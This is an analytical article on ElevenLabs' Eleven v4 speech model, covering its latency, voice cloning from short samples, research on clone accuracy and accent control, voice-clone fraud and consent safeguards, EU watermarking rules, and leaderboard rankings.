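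Before v4, ElevenLabs described the trade-off between speed and quality as permanent. *Understanding latency* concludes that v3's quality is impossible at Flash's speed, because Flash models are smaller and take more shortcuts. Vapi, a platform for building voice agents, measured a median time to first data of 758 ms for v3 and 265 ms for the older Turbo v2.5. ElevenLabs now claims that v4 Turbo is as fast as Flash v2.5 and more expressive than any of its earlier real-time models. A new architecture could make that possible, but the admitted loss of quality suggests that the trade-off has only shrunk.

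The name "Turbo" can mislead customers who used the older models. ElevenLabs' *Do you offer an AI model for conversational purposes or for chatbots?* lists Turbo v2.5's latency as around 300 ms and recommends Flash instead. Flash was faster at the time, though ElevenLabs' *Meet Flash* says it had slightly less emotional depth than the Turbo models of the time. ElevenLabs (2026) now lists the same median latency for v4 Turbo and Flash v2.5 in the description of its Python software, updated in late November, so speed is no longer a reason to choose one over the other.

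| | Eleven v4 Turbo | Flash v2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Median inference latency, according to ElevenLabs | About 100 ms | About 100 ms |
| Coval's median on 8 September | Not yet released | 185 ms |
| Languages | More than 90 | 32 |
| Audio tags | Yes | Not among its listed features |
| Loss of quality | Small, compared with v4 | Slight, compared with Multilingual v2 |

Flash still costs less, and it may be enough for an agent that reads out delivery times in English. The case for Turbo is stronger when an agent has to calm an angry customer or speak a language outside Flash's 32, such as Catalan.

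ElevenLabs reports that professional voice clones can be slower to respond than its stock voices and instant clones, so a company that wants its agent to use a professional clone of its brand voice should test that voice's speed. Distance also affects speed. With Flash, ElevenLabs tells customers in North America, Europe and South East Asia to expect the first data in 100 to 150 ms, and those in South Asia and North East Asia in 150 to 200 ms.

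### Turbo and ElevenAgents as one system

Staniszewski and Dabkowski say that their teams optimised Turbo and ElevenAgents together, while other platforms combine parts from different vendors. This could save time because a single company can run the LLM and the speech model in the same data centre, keep connections open between them and adjust how much text the speech model waits for. Keeping connections open saved only 47 ms by itself for Flash v2.5 in Gradium's test from Paris.

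Eleven Realtime, the company's ready-made bundle, provides some evidence for tuning a whole agent. *Introducing Eleven Realtime* (Kim, 2026) reports that Artificial Analysis tested two versions with 1,000 spoken questions. The Max version began its answers after 0.57 seconds on average, and the cheaper Mini after 0.62 seconds. Both are faster than the low end of LiveKit's range, 0.7 seconds, but nearly three times the average human pause. Recorded questions are also easier to handle than the speech of real callers, who hesitate and restart their sentences.

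Kim does not name the speech model inside Eleven Realtime, so the result can't be credited to Turbo. A direct test of the claim would run Turbo in both ElevenAgents and a competing platform, with the same LLM and the same calls, and compare the delays. Customers can run this test because ElevenLabs also sells Turbo through its API.

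## Voice cloning from about ten seconds of audio

ElevenLabs says that Eleven v4 can clone a voice from about ten seconds of recorded speech, a figure Webrazzi repeated. According to the Japanese press release in エンタメラッシュ, the clones now capture a person's voice and way of talking more faithfully than before. The release gives no listening test or similarity score.

Cloning a voice from a short sample predates v4. An earlier ElevenLabs help page already gave ten seconds as the minimum, and in 2023 Microsoft researchers cloned voices from three seconds of speech with a research model called VALL-E. *Gemini 3.8 TTS can design voices from prompts and clone them* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Google asks for 30 seconds of audio, after a consent check. The minimum sample length is therefore a poor guide to the quality of a system's clones.

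### How a short recording steers the model

Researchers have published two main ways to clone a voice without retraining the speech model. The first uses a separate network, called a speaker encoder, to turn the recording r into a list of a few hundred numbers, v = f(r). Engineers train the encoder on recordings of thousands of people until two recordings of the same person produce similar lists, whatever the words, and recordings of different people produce different ones. The speech model then uses v as it would use the list for a stock voice. The list is too short to capture all of a person's habits of speech.

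VALL-E used the second method, which treats the recording as a prompt. A codec turns the recording into coded slices r₁, …, r_m. The model receives these slices, the transcript y of the recording and the new text x, and continues the sequence with new slices a₁, …, a_T, which have the probability

P(a₁, …, a_T | r₁, …, r_m, y, x).

The speaker rarely changes partway through a training recording, so the most likely continuation is in the same voice. The continuation also tends to keep the same room echo, background hum and mood.

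ElevenLabs' *Voice cloning* says the company's instant clones use the sample as a "live reference" during generation, which could mean either method. It warns that noise and compression in the sample affect the result. Staniszewski and Dabkowski credit a new method in v4 for capturing speakers' identities, which could improve on either of those methods.

### What ten seconds can carry

Ten seconds of audio is enough to capture timbre, the quality that distinguishes two voices at the same pitch. Timbre depends largely on the size and shape of the throat and mouth, so every vowel provides evidence of it. A short sample also shows the speaker's usual pitch and pace, and some of the accent.

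A recording of about ten seconds can't show how a person laughs, shouts or cries unless they do so in it. ElevenLabs acknowledges that an instant clone made from calm narration may sound different when a script calls for strong emotion.

Rare sounds are missing for a similar reason. Suppose a person produces 12 speech sounds per second, and one sound accounts for one in 1,000 of them. The chance of hearing it at least once in ten seconds is 1 − 0.999¹²⁰, or about 11%. The chance rises to about 76% in two minutes and nearly 100% in half an hour.

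The model has to fill these gaps with what it learned from other speakers. A simple statistical estimate illustrates the likely effect. Let x̄ be a trait measured over n seconds of someone's speech, such as how much their pitch varies, and let μ be the average for all speakers. A cautious estimate of the person's true value is

(n·x̄ + k·μ) / (n + k),

where k expresses how strongly the estimate leans towards the average. With k = 10, a ten-second sample puts the estimate halfway between the person and the average. A two-minute sample gives the person's own speech 92% of the weight. Speech models don't calculate this formula, but it gives a reason to expect clones from short samples to sound more ordinary than the people they imitate.

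### Instant and professional clones

ElevenLabs sells two kinds of clone. For an instant clone, the speech model stays unchanged and uses the sample as a reference each time it generates speech. For a professional clone, the company fine-tunes the model on a much longer recording, so the model itself learns how the person speaks. ElevenLabs says professional clones are more consistent and handle a wider range of emotion. The Japanese release recommends them especially for speech in the language the person normally uses.

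| | Instant clone | Professional clone |
|---|---|---|
| Method | Sample guides each generation | Further training on the person's recordings |
| Minimum or recommended audio | Minimum 10 seconds; 1–2 minutes recommended before v4 | 30 minutes or more recommended |
| Time to create | Seconds | Minutes or 2–4 hours, depending on the ElevenLabs page |
| Who may create it | Anyone with the necessary rights to the voice | The speaker, who must also verify it |

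The two-to-four-hour figure comes from ElevenLabs' *Clone your voice in every language, in minutes*, which also recommends one to five minutes of audio for an instant clone. Ten seconds is enough to make a clone, but the company's recommended minimum is six times as long.

More audio helps only if the recording is good. ElevenLabs can separate one speaker from a recorded meeting or interview, but the process leaves faint distortions. In a professional clone, these distortions become part of the training data, and the model may learn them as part of the voice.

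### Measuring similarity

Listener tests are the most direct way to measure similarity. Synthesia, a company that makes AI video and voices, asked 100 native English speakers which of several clones best matched the original speaker. The test covered 17 speakers with accents including Indian, Turkish and French, and Synthesia's own model came first. This kind of test only ranks the clones against each other, so the winner may still sound quite unlike the original speaker.

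Automatic tests use a speaker encoder again. If e_o is the encoder's list of numbers for the original recording and e_c is the list for the clone, the similarity score is

s = (e_o · e_c) / (‖e_o‖ ‖e_c‖).

A score of 1 means that the two lists point in exactly the same direction. The score takes little compute and is useful for comparing thousands of clips. But engineers train encoders to ignore whatever varies between recordings of the same person, such as mood, so a clone can score well and still sound wrong to someone who knows the speaker.

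Zhou, Bianchi and colleagues (2026), in *Voice “Cloning” is Style Transfer*, found differences of this kind. They recorded 86 non-native English speakers living in the United States reading a standard nine-sentence passage, then cloned each voice with Eleven v3 and two open models, Coqui-XTTS and Chatterbox. They made each clone from one recorded sentence and had it speak the next, so the model never received the person's own reading of the sentence being generated. A group of 177 American listeners then rated originals and clones in mixed order, without knowing which were which.

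Listeners rated the clones as warmer, more authoritative, more like customer service staff and more human than the real speakers. These differences were statistically significant for each of the three models. The team then trained software to identify 43 of the speakers from basic features of the sound, once on the original recordings and once on the clones.

| Measurement | Original voices | Clones |
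|---|---|---|
| Average warmth rating, from 1 to 5 | 2.4 | 2.8 |
| Speakers identified correctly, first classifier | 85% | 53% |
| Speakers identified correctly, second classifier | 80% | 55% |
| Women mistaken for men | 7.4% | 17.2% |
| Men mistaken for women | 2.9% | 9.3% |

The clones had become harder to tell apart, but they kept much of each person's identity. The software still identified more than half of them, compared with the 2.3% expected from guessing among 43 speakers.

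Accents changed the most. According to the project page for *Voice "Cloning" is Style Transfer*, an accent classifier reclassified 78% of the non-native speakers as having a native English accent after ElevenLabs cloned their voices, compared with 100% for Coqui-XTTS. Eleven v4 may change accents more, because by default it gives a voice the native accent of the script's language. Some customers will want this, but someone trying to preserve a parent's voice may not.

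When Zhou and colleagues used samples averaging 37 seconds instead of about five, the clones shifted in the same ways. Reducing the expressiveness setting in ElevenLabs made no difference either. Since longer samples didn't help, missing information, as in the formula above, can't be the whole explanation. The models may also be biased toward polished, standard speech, perhaps because it is common in their training data.

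Bakkouche, McGhee and colleagues (2025) reached a more favourable result when they asked listeners to rate human speech and clones from ElevenLabs and two open models for naturalness and similarity. ElevenLabs' clones scored about as well as the human speech, while the others scored lower. The two studies are compatible, because a clone can closely resemble someone and still make them sound warmer or less foreign. Zhou and colleagues also chose speakers whose accents gave the models more to change.

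Unusual voices are another difficult case. The Acoustical Society of America's *AI Voices Are Easier to Understand than Human Voices* describes three experiments with voice clones of 12 people, six of whom had dysphonia, a disorder that can make a voice hoarse or weak. The researchers made each clone from about one minute of speech and tested the clones on more than 60 listeners to find out whether cloning preserves disordered speech well enough for training clinicians. If the clones are easier to understand, as the title indicates, they probably lose part of the disorder. That would suit patients who want to be understood, but it would make the clones less useful for teaching students to recognise the condition.

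All of these experiments used models older than v4. Zhou and colleagues have published their code and recordings, and repeating their test with v4 and ten-second samples would be a good check on ElevenLabs' claim.

### Whether people can tell a clone from the person

Listeners can mistake an imperfect clone for a real person because they rarely have the original voice to compare it with. Barrington, Cooper and Farid tested this in *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones* (2025), using clones made with ElevenLabs' software. When participants heard a real voice and its clone, they judged the two to be the same person about 80% of the time. When they were asked whether a single voice was real or AI-generated, they recognised the AI voices only about 60% of the time.

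Lavan and colleagues reported a similar result in *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic* (2025). Their participants judged 58% of clones to be human, compared with 62% of real human voices. Given equal numbers of each, they would be right about 52% of the time, barely better than guessing. They were better at detecting synthetic voices that didn't imitate a particular person, judging only 41% of those to be human.

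These participants knew some of the voices might be artificial, but someone who answers a call from what sounds like a frightened relative has no such warning and has to decide quickly.

### Impersonation and fraud

Criminals have already used cloned voices to target experienced people who have staff to advise them. In February 2025, callers imitating Italy's defence minister, Guido Crosetto, asked wealthy business figures for money to free kidnapped journalists. Massimo Moratti, the former owner of the football club Inter Milan, transferred nearly €1 million, which the police later traced and froze. In May 2025, the FBI warned that impostors were using AI-generated voice messages to pose as senior American officials. Weeks later, someone imitating Secretary of State Marco Rubio contacted three foreign ministers, a governor and a member of Congress.

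Official figures measure losses to impersonation fraud, but not how much of it involves voice cloning. The US Federal Trade Commission reported in March 2025 that consumers had lost $2.95 billion to impostor scams in 2024, out of $12.5 billion lost to all fraud. Most impostor scams don't need a cloned voice, and victims often can't tell whether the caller used one. NBC Miami notes that little research exists on how often audio scams involve AI, and that criminals were posing as relatives in trouble well before the technology existed.

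In the best-known case involving ElevenLabs, New Hampshire voters received calls in January 2024 in which a fake Joe Biden voice told them not to vote in the primary. Bloomberg reported that ElevenLabs had suspended the account of the person who made the recording. Regulators fined the political consultant behind the calls $6 million, and the Federal Communications Commission banned robocalls with AI-generated voices.

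The trust that Zhou and colleagues measured could make such calls more effective. On a questionnaire, their listeners said they were more willing to follow advice from the clones than from the original speakers, and more comfortable with the idea of an intimate conversation with the clones. These answers don't show how people would behave on a real call.

### ElevenLabs' safeguards

ElevenLabs requires customers to have the rights or permission to use any voice they clone. For professional clones, it also uses Voice CAPTCHA, which checks that the person creating the clone has the same voice as the uploaded recordings. The similarity threshold for such a check has to be strict enough to reject people who upload someone else's voice, but lenient enough to accept honest customers who have a cold or a different microphone.

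The check for instant clones, which need the least audio, is less clear. ElevenLabs' technical explanation says both instant and professional clones include Voice CAPTCHA, while its customer page mentions it only for professional clones. The Japanese release says the company uses it when customers create clones, without distinguishing between the two kinds. ElevenLabs concedes that verification can't guarantee that a recording belongs to the person who submits it, and its terms make the customer responsible for having permission.

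*Do These 6 AI Voice Cloning Companies Do Enough to Prevent Misuse?*, a 2025 review by the American consumer organisation Consumer Reports, concludes that four of the six services failed to take basic steps against unauthorised cloning. According to NBC Miami, ElevenLabs, Speechify, PlayHT and Lovo only required users to tick a box confirming that the speaker had agreed. ElevenLabs also charged $5. Descript had the strongest protection because it asked for a recording of the speaker reading a specific consent statement.

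NBC Miami quotes Resemble AI's reply that it had robust safeguards, but quotes no reply from ElevenLabs. The Consumer Reports review predates v4, and ElevenLabs may have tightened its checks since. If instant clones now require Voice CAPTCHA, that would answer the review's main criticism. Consumer Reports wants every company to have a technical way to confirm consent, and argues that products with minimal safeguards may already break consumer protection law.

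Other measures take effect after someone has made a clone. ElevenLabs acts against accounts when it confirms misuse, as it did over the Biden calls, but by then the audio may have reached its victims. Since 2023, the company has also offered a classifier that estimates whether a clip came from its models, and it now watermarks its audio.

### The EU's duty to mark synthetic audio

Article 50(2) of the EU's AI Act requires providers of systems that generate audio, images, video or text to mark the output so that software can recognise it as artificial. *EU Finalises Transparency Rules for AI-Generated Content* (2026), a summary of the official guidelines by the law firm Paul, Weiss, notes that the rule can also cover narrow tools such as voice cloners. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is greater. At an annual turnover of $600 million, ElevenLabs'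 3% limit would be $18 million, close to the fixed limit.

The obligation began on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act shortly before that date. Steptoe, another law firm, explains that providers who placed their system on the market before 2 August have until 2 December to comply. AKOS, the Slovenian communications regulator, also says the extension covers only those earlier systems.

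ElevenLabs released v4 on 28 September, eight weeks after the cut-off. If v4 counts as a new system, it gets no extension, and ElevenLabs had to mark v4's audio from the day of release. But Article 50 applies to AI systems, not to the models inside them, and ElevenLabs was selling its text-to-speech service long before August. The company could therefore argue that v4 was an update to an existing system with a deadline of 2 December. Dina gave that date for the company's core product, but wrote before v4 was released.

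The Act defines "placing on the market" as first making a system available in the EU. It is unclear from this definition whether an old service becomes a new system when it gets a new model. The earlier date was safer for ElevenLabs to follow. The question now matters only for audio generated between 28 September and 2 December, because both interpretations require marking after that.

ElevenLabs says that it embeds SynthID, a watermark developed by Google DeepMind, in the audio it generates. In May, InfoQ (2026) listed the company among SynthID's adopters, along with OpenAI and Nvidia. Fletcher writes in *Detecting audio generated by ElevenLabs with SynthID* that people can't hear the watermark and that it survives trimming, faster playback, conversion to another file type and the removal of metadata.

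A simpler kind of watermark shows how software can detect something that people can't hear. Suppose the generator adds a faint pattern of pluses and minuses, w₁, …, w_N, to the audio, with strength ε. The detector knows the pattern and calculates

(1/N) · (x₁w₁ + … + x_N w_N),

where x₁, …, x_N are the measurements in the clip. In unmarked audio the terms tend to cancel out and the average is close to zero. In marked audio it is close to ε. Random variation shrinks in proportion to 1/√N, so a clip 100 times as long gives a result ten times as precise. SynthID is more elaborate, but it too depends on a signal spread through the sound.

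A watermark alone may not be enough. The EU's voluntary Code of Practice calls for at least two kinds of marking for audio, such as a watermark and digitally signed metadata. Metadata can record who made a file and when, while a watermark can survive if someone removes the metadata. The European Commission listed 266 signatories on 18 November, including OpenAI, Microsoft and Resemble AI, but not ElevenLabs. Companies that don't sign the Code have to show regulators that their own measures are adequate.

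ElevenLabs' customers also have duties, and the extension to December did not apply to them. Anyone who publishes a deepfake, which includes a convincing imitation of a real person's voice, must disclose that it is artificial. The provider's hidden watermark does not satisfy this requirement, and the Code calls for a spoken disclaimer on audio-only deepfakes. Voice agents must tell callers that they are talking to an AI system and on whose behalf it is acting, unless it is obvious that they are talking to an AI system.

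Marking helps the public only if people can check for it. Google DeepMind's *Google SynthID* announces that the company is opening its detector to everyone, and names OpenAI, Nvidia, Kakao and, soon, Apple as partners whose content the detector covers. ElevenLabs is not on the list, though the list may be incomplete. From 2 February 2027, EU rules will require watermark detectors to work together, so that someone with a suspicious recording won't have to try each company's tool.

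## One voice in more than 90 languages

A cloned voice can also read scripts in languages its owner has never spoken. Staniszewski and Dabkowski say that a voice recorded in any of v4's more than 90 languages now speaks the others with a native accent while still sounding like the same person. A Korean actor in a dubbed film could deliver English lines without a Korean accent. Researchers have found it hard to combine a native accent with the speaker's own voice, because the model has to copy the voice from a recording but ignore the accent.

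### Why an accent follows a voice

A recording of someone speaking French contains the timbre of their voice along with French vowels, rhythm and stress, with no labels showing which features belong to the person and which to the language. Training rarely teaches the difference, because a model usually learns to clone a voice by continuing a recording in the same language, where copying the speaker's pronunciation is always right. When a customer later combines a French sample with an English script, the model copies the French pronunciation too, a problem researchers call accent leakage.

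Cho and Lee (2026), in *Accent Analogy Guidance*, offer a rough formula for the difficulty. Let c be the sample, y the script and x the new speech. The evidence connecting the speech to the sample is then

log p(c | x, y) = log p(s | x) + log p(k | x) + constant,

where s is the speaker and k is the accent of the sample. Many models have a setting for how strongly the sample influences the result. It multiplies both terms by the same number, so a higher value brings a closer likeness and a stronger accent, and a lower value weakens both. Cho and Lee tried seven more elaborate adjustments on OmniVoice, an open speech model. At a given accent, none kept much more of the voice than the simple setting did.

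### How published systems separate the two

Older systems often give the model a language label. Others train the speaker encoder against a second network that predicts the language from the encoder's list of numbers. As the predictions get worse, less information about the language remains in the list.

In *Region-Aware Masking for Accent-Robust Cross-Lingual Text-to-Speech*, Li, Mehta and colleagues at Netflix (2026) changed the training examples instead. They used F5-TTS, an open model that learns by reconstructing hidden stretches of recordings. They joined English clips to Spanish clips by other speakers, hid parts of each pair and had the model fill the gaps from the text and the remaining sound. This trained the model to produce one language next to sound from another.

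Twenty native English speakers rated the resulting English for foreign accent, from 0 (none) to 5 (very strong), and noted whether the voice had changed. The table gives the results for French and Portuguese samples, which the extra training did not include.

| Training | Average accent | Clips with a changed voice | Same voice, at most a very slight accent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 4.21 | 1.5% | 3.1% |
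| Joined clips, one random stretch hidden | 1.05 | 10.0% | 64.5% |
| Joined clips, most of both hidden | 0.69 | 15.1% | 69.6% |
| Joined clips, most of one hidden | 0.48 | 42.1% | 51.3% |

The last version had the weakest accent but often didn't sound like the speaker. It left one clip completely audible, so most of the sound available to the model came from the wrong person. The model probably learned to rely less on the voice in the sample.

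Developers can also steer a finished model without training it again. Zheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Closed-Loop Dual-Reference Guidance for Accent Control in Cross-Lingual Voice Cloning*, made a second sample for each French speaker by taking a native English recording and changing its timbre to match the speaker's. They then mixed the model's predictions from the two samples:

v = (1 − λ)·v_French + λ·v_English.

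Here v is the direction from noise to speech that a flow-matching model predicts, and λ is the share given to the native sample. With λ = 0.33, a language detector gave French an average probability of 2.5%, compared with 9.3% for ordinary cloning. Similarity to the speaker fell only from 0.601 to 0.559, whereas the native sample alone gave 0.404. The improvement in accent was often too small for listeners to notice. In 60 comparisons, they preferred the new method's pronunciation in 17 and ordinary cloning's in four, and the other 39 were ties.

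To remove the accent, Cho and Lee take a synthetic voice that speaks both Korean and English and calculate how the model's prediction changes when the sample switches from one language to the other. Since the voice is the same, the difference d should contain only the accent. The system then subtracts β·d from each prediction, where β sets the strength of the correction.

They tried this on Korean lines from real videos, dubbed into English. A language model rated the accent from 1 to 5, with 5 for native speech. The correction raised the score from 3.51 to 4.28 but lowered similarity to the speaker from 0.429 to 0.294. Reducing the sample's influence until the accent was about as good left a similarity of 0.034. Twelve listeners also heard lines from another Korean collection. They judged the corrected speech more native in 85% of decided comparisons, but the uncorrected speech closer to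 the real speaker in 77%.

In all three studies, a weaker accent came with a lower similarity score. Part of that loss may come from the accent itself, because speaker encoders can give two different voices a higher similarity score when they share an accent. The original model in the Netflix test had both the strongest accent and the highest similarity. Zheng and colleagues scored the same speech with two encoders of the same design. At a stronger setting, similarity fell by 0.020 on the encoder with Chinese training data and by 0.104 on the other. Their listeners had no clear preference between the corrected and ordinary clones for likeness. But the Netflix listeners did notice changed voices, so listeners in a test of v4 should judge accent and likeness separately.

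### Eleven v4's native accent

When ElevenLabs announced Multilingual v2, it presented as an advantage that a voice would keep its original accent, among other characteristics, in every language. Eleven v4 drops the original accent by default. According to the Japanese release in エンタメラッシュ, the voice stays the same but speaks like a native speaker of the script's language. The release describes voice and manner of speaking as handled separately but doesn't explain how.

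Staniszewski and Dabkowski also say that a voice no longer drifts back to its source accent during a generation. Drift is a risk for any model that predicts speech slice by slice, because one slightly French vowel makes another more likely. The founders call v4's hold on the target accent "noticeably stronger" than before but give no figure. The three studies tested short lines, so they can't show whether the accent holds over long texts. Native listeners could check this by rating the accent in the first and last 20 seconds of a ten-minute reading.

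The Japanese release is more cautious than the launch post. It warns that results depend on the original voice and on the language, and that both likeness and accent can be less faithful in languages the speaker doesn't normally use. Customers should therefore listen to the actual output before they publish it. Cho and Lee found large differences of this kind within one model. With the same default settings, OmniVoice's English scored 2.15 for accent when the samples were Korean and 1.17 when they were Chinese. Their correction raised the scores to 3.49 and 2.32, so the gap remained. (The samples came from different collections, which may explain some of it.)

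Most of this research also concerns speech in English, the language with the most recordings. Zheng and colleagues and the Netflix team tested only English as the target language. They didn't test an English speaker's clone reading Catalan or Cantonese, for example, but ElevenLabs' claim for v4 covers every such combination. With 90 languages, there are 8,010 (90 × 89) pairs of source and target languages.

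### What it means to support a language

BeyondWords, an audio publishing service that offers ElevenLabs' voices, lists 74 languages for v3, including Assamese, Cebuano and Chichewa. If v4 dropped none of these, it added at least 17. A language is supported if the model accepts text and produces speech in it. The industry has no common minimum for how accurate or natural that speech must be, so speech in a supported language may sound native or be merely understandable. BeyondWords tells customers that voices usually perform best in the language and accent of their original recordings.

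According to its Japanese release, ElevenLabs focused on improving quality over v3 in some languages, including Japanese, Brazilian Portuguese, Mandarin and Cantonese. The release describes gains in pronunciation, rhythm, emotion and naturalness, but gives no score for any language.

Seven weeks after the launch, ElevenLabs (2026) announced that it was acquiring Kotoba, a Japanese voice AI lab that Noriyuki Kojima and Jungo Kasai founded in 2023. According to the announcement, Japanese is difficult partly because sentences often omit the subject, vocabulary changes with the listener, and a pause can mean that someone is thinking. A speech model can help with tone and pauses, but in a voice agent the LLM chooses the words, so an agent with perfect pronunciation could still choose rude ones.

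Some languages have far more recorded speech than others. For bilingual training, Li and colleagues used 21.2 million English clips and 9.3 million Spanish clips, each at least two seconds long. That is at least about 11,800 hours of English and 5,200 hours of Spanish. A developer is unlikely to find as much recorded Chichewa. With fewer recordings, a model is trained on fewer names and rare words and must rely more on patterns from other languages.

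A large number of speakers doesn't guarantee good synthetic speech either. Bengali has more than 200 million speakers, and *BanglaBox* (2026) reports listeners' ratings of several Bengali speech systems. Google's system scored 4.27 for naturalness, Microsoft's Azure 4.13, and IndicF5, an open model for Indian languages, 3.89. The BanglaBox team adapted an existing model with a purpose-made collection of Bengali recordings and scored 4.56. The result suggests that carefully chosen recordings can make up for some of the shortage, although the team was testing its own system and its margin of error slightly overlaps Google's.

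### Word error rate and native listeners

The usual automatic test of multilingual speech has a speech-to-text model transcribe the audio, then compares the transcript with the script. The word error rate (WER) is

WER = (S + D + I) / N,

where S is the number of substituted words, D the number of missing words, I the number of extra words and N the number of words in the script. Suppose the script is "The train to Lisbon leaves at nine tomorrow morning" and the transcript is "The train to Lisbon leaves at five tomorrow". One word is wrong and one is missing, so the WER is 2/9, or 22%. Chinese and Japanese don't put spaces between words, so testers usually count characters instead.

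WER is a poor measure of accent, because speech-to-text models can transcribe accented speech correctly. On Netflix's own Spanish samples, the original model had an accent score of 4.28 and a WER of 5.1%. The version trained with most of both clips hidden had an accent score of 0.32 and a WER of 6.0%. Listeners heard a strong accent almost disappear, but the increase in WER was too small to be meaningful with 20 samples.

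The transcriber's mistakes also raise the speech model's measured WER. If the speech model gets 2% of words wrong and the transcriber mishears 3% of the rest, the measured WER is roughly 1 − 0.98 × 0.97, or 5%. In a language where the transcriber mishears 15%, the same quality of speech gets a WER of about 17%. This particularly affects rarely recorded languages, because speech-to-text models also have less training data for them. Testers can correct for this by transcribing native speakers reading the same script and comparing the two rates.

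Native listeners can judge accent, rhythm and naturalness directly, but testers have to recruit them for every language. They also agree more on some questions than on others. The 20 listeners in the Netflix study agreed almost perfectly about accent (0.98, where 1 is complete agreement), but only moderately about whether the voice had changed (0.53).

Public test sets cover only a fraction of v4's languages. According to the *ZONOS2 Technical Report* (2026), the widely used Seed-TTS-Eval covers only Chinese and English, CV3-Eval covers nine languages, and a set from the company MiniMax covers 24. Even if v4 supports all 24, more than 60 of its languages are missing from MiniMax's set. That set also uses just two sample recordings per language, so a model's score for Thai, for example, depends on how well it copies two voices. The ZONOS2 team built a new set that covers up to 17 languages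 and includes spontaneous speech.

Published comparisons that include ElevenLabs mostly predate v4. *Qwen-Audio-3.0-TTS* (2026), a report on a speech model from Alibaba's Qwen team, compares voice cloning in 16 languages and includes Eleven v3. In this test, which Qwen's developers ran, the Qwen model had the best results in Japanese, Korean, Russian, Arabic, Malay and Thai, so v3 trailed a rival in at least one of the languages that ElevenLabs later worked on. Two days after v4's release, Hugging Face's *Open TTS Leaderboard* (2026) introduced a public ranking for multilingual speech and voice cloning. It focuses on open-source models, so it is more useful for choosing an alternative to v4 than for checking ElevenLabs' claims.

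### Switching language during a call

The Japanese release says that an agent with Turbo keeps the same voice when a caller asks to switch languages, for example from English to Spanish. The speech-to-text model must recognise the switch and transcribe the Spanish correctly, and the LLM must reply in Spanish, so the agent is limited to languages that both of them and Turbo can handle.

The language is also harder to identify when the speech model starts speaking before the reply is complete, because the first word may exist in more than one language. A reply that begins with "No" could be English or Spanish, which pronounce the vowel differently. The agent can pass the language to the speech model with the text so that the model doesn't have to guess.

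Callers also mix languages within a sentence, which linguists call code-switching. ElevenLabs' first multilingual model had trouble with this. The company's *eleven multilingual v1* warned that "11" or "radio" in a Spanish text might be read in English, and advised customers to write out numbers in the target language. *RW-Voice-EQ Bench* (2026), a listening test of 31 speech systems and settings, includes code-switching among its seven test areas. It collected about 786,000 human ratings, roughly 20 per recording, and included Eleven v3 but not v4.

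When a script contains two languages, it is also unclear which language's native accent the voice should use. An agent speaking Spanish to a customer in Miami may have to read out "Coral Way" or "Biscayne Boulevard". An English pronunciation matches the street signs, but a Spanish one may be closer to how the caller would say them.

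## How Eleven v4 compares with rival speech models

ElevenLabs says that Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, ranked v4 first, and that listeners in ElevenLabs' own blind tests preferred v4 to competing models about 75% of the time. The ranking is the better evidence because ElevenLabs did not run it, but it covers only English speech, and the top-ranked model changed repeatedly in 2026. A 75% preference rate would be a far larger lead than the gaps Artificial Analysis found between leading models in the months before v4.

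### How votes become a ranking

In Artificial Analysis's Speech Arena, a listener hears two clips of the same text by different models and picks one. The models' names stay hidden until after the vote. The listener has to play a minimum portion of each clip and can't call a tie. Artificial Analysis plays all clips at about the same loudness so that a model can't win by being louder. Most votes come from a paid panel, which for English consists of native speakers living in the United States or Britain.

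The company converts the votes into Elo scores, a kind of rating that comes from chess. The gap between two scores predicts how often listeners will prefer one model to the other. If models A and B have scores R_A and R_B, then

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−(R_A − R_B)/400)).

Equal scores predict an even split, and a lead of 100 points predicts that A will win 64% of the time.

Chess federations update a player's rating after each event, so the order of the games affects the result. Artificial Analysis instead fits a Bradley–Terry model, which takes the whole history of votes at once and finds the scores that make those votes most probable. In other words, it maximises the sum of

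log P(winner beats loser)

over all the votes, though it gives less weight to pairs of models that have met very often. A vote from last year counts as much as one from yesterday. This suits speech models better than chess players, because a model doesn't improve with practice. When a company releases a substantially updated model, Artificial Analysis lists it as a new entry that starts without votes. LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena* (2023), a similar ranking for text chatbots, compared two dated versions of GPT-4 in this way after users wondered whether an update had changed its performance.

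For a model that wins about half its comparisons, the 95% margin of error on its score is roughly 680/√n points, where n is the number of comparisons. The margin is about 17 points after 1,600 comparisons, and reducing it to two points would take about 116,000 comparisons.

### Provider Voices and Controlled Voice

Artificial Analysis runs two leaderboards, which different models can lead. On the Provider Voices leaderboard, each model speaks in its maker's stock voices. The testers normally choose eight voices per model, two for each combination of male or female and American or British. They pick prominent voices with a neutral style, though a company can request particular ones. The samples are close to what a new customer would hear, but a company with better voice actors has an advantage even if its model is no better.

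The Controlled Voice board removes that advantage by having every model clone the same reference recordings. Eight professional speakers supply the English voices. Nine other languages, including Japanese, Hindi and Arabic, have one man and one woman each, and native speakers vote. However, voters compare the two clips with each other, so a clone that drifts from the original towards a more pleasant voice, as the clones in Zhou and colleagues' study did, might gain votes.

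Scores from the two boards are not comparable, because Artificial Analysis calculates each board separately and fixes one model on each at 1,000 points.

Eleven v4 ranked first on the Provider Voices board at its launch, but not on the Controlled Voice board. Inworld's Realtime TTS-2 was ahead of Cartesia's Sonic 3.6 on the latter in early September, and by the time v4 came out, Alibaba's Qwen-Audio-3.1-TTS had taken first place with 1,177 points, according to 华尔街见闻's *全球权威AI评测平台：阿里语音合成大模型能力得分全球第一*. ElevenLabs could therefore claim the most popular combination of model and stock voices in English, but that does not show that v4 is the best choice for customers who want to use a cloned voice or who need Japanese.

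Listeners choose the clip that sounds more natural, so their votes, like ElevenLabs' own tests, don't show how well a model follows audio tags. The ranking also doesn't measure how much a model varies between takes, because Artificial Analysis generates each clip only once. In a separate pronunciation test, reviewers give yes-or-no judgements on difficult passages, such as "6'2"", an email address, or the two meanings of "wound", and the score is the share of "yes" judgements.

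### The field before v4

The table shows part of the Provider Voices board from Artificial Analysis' *Speech Arena Leaderboard* at the beginning of August 2026, eight weeks before v4. The full board had 92 models. The last column shows the cost of an hour of speech, assuming an hour is 54,000 characters.

| Rank | Maker and model | Score | Price per million characters | Price per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
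| 1 | Speechify Simba 3.2 | 1,229 ± 16 | $10.00 | $0.54 |
| 2 | Alibaba Qwen-Audio-3.0-TTS-Plus | 1,227 ± 16 | $27.60 | $1.49 |
| 3 | Google Gemini 3.1 Flash TTS | 1,212 ± 13 | $18.30 | $0.99 |
| 5 | Cartesia Sonic 3.5 | 1,202 ± 14 | $49.00 | $2.65 |
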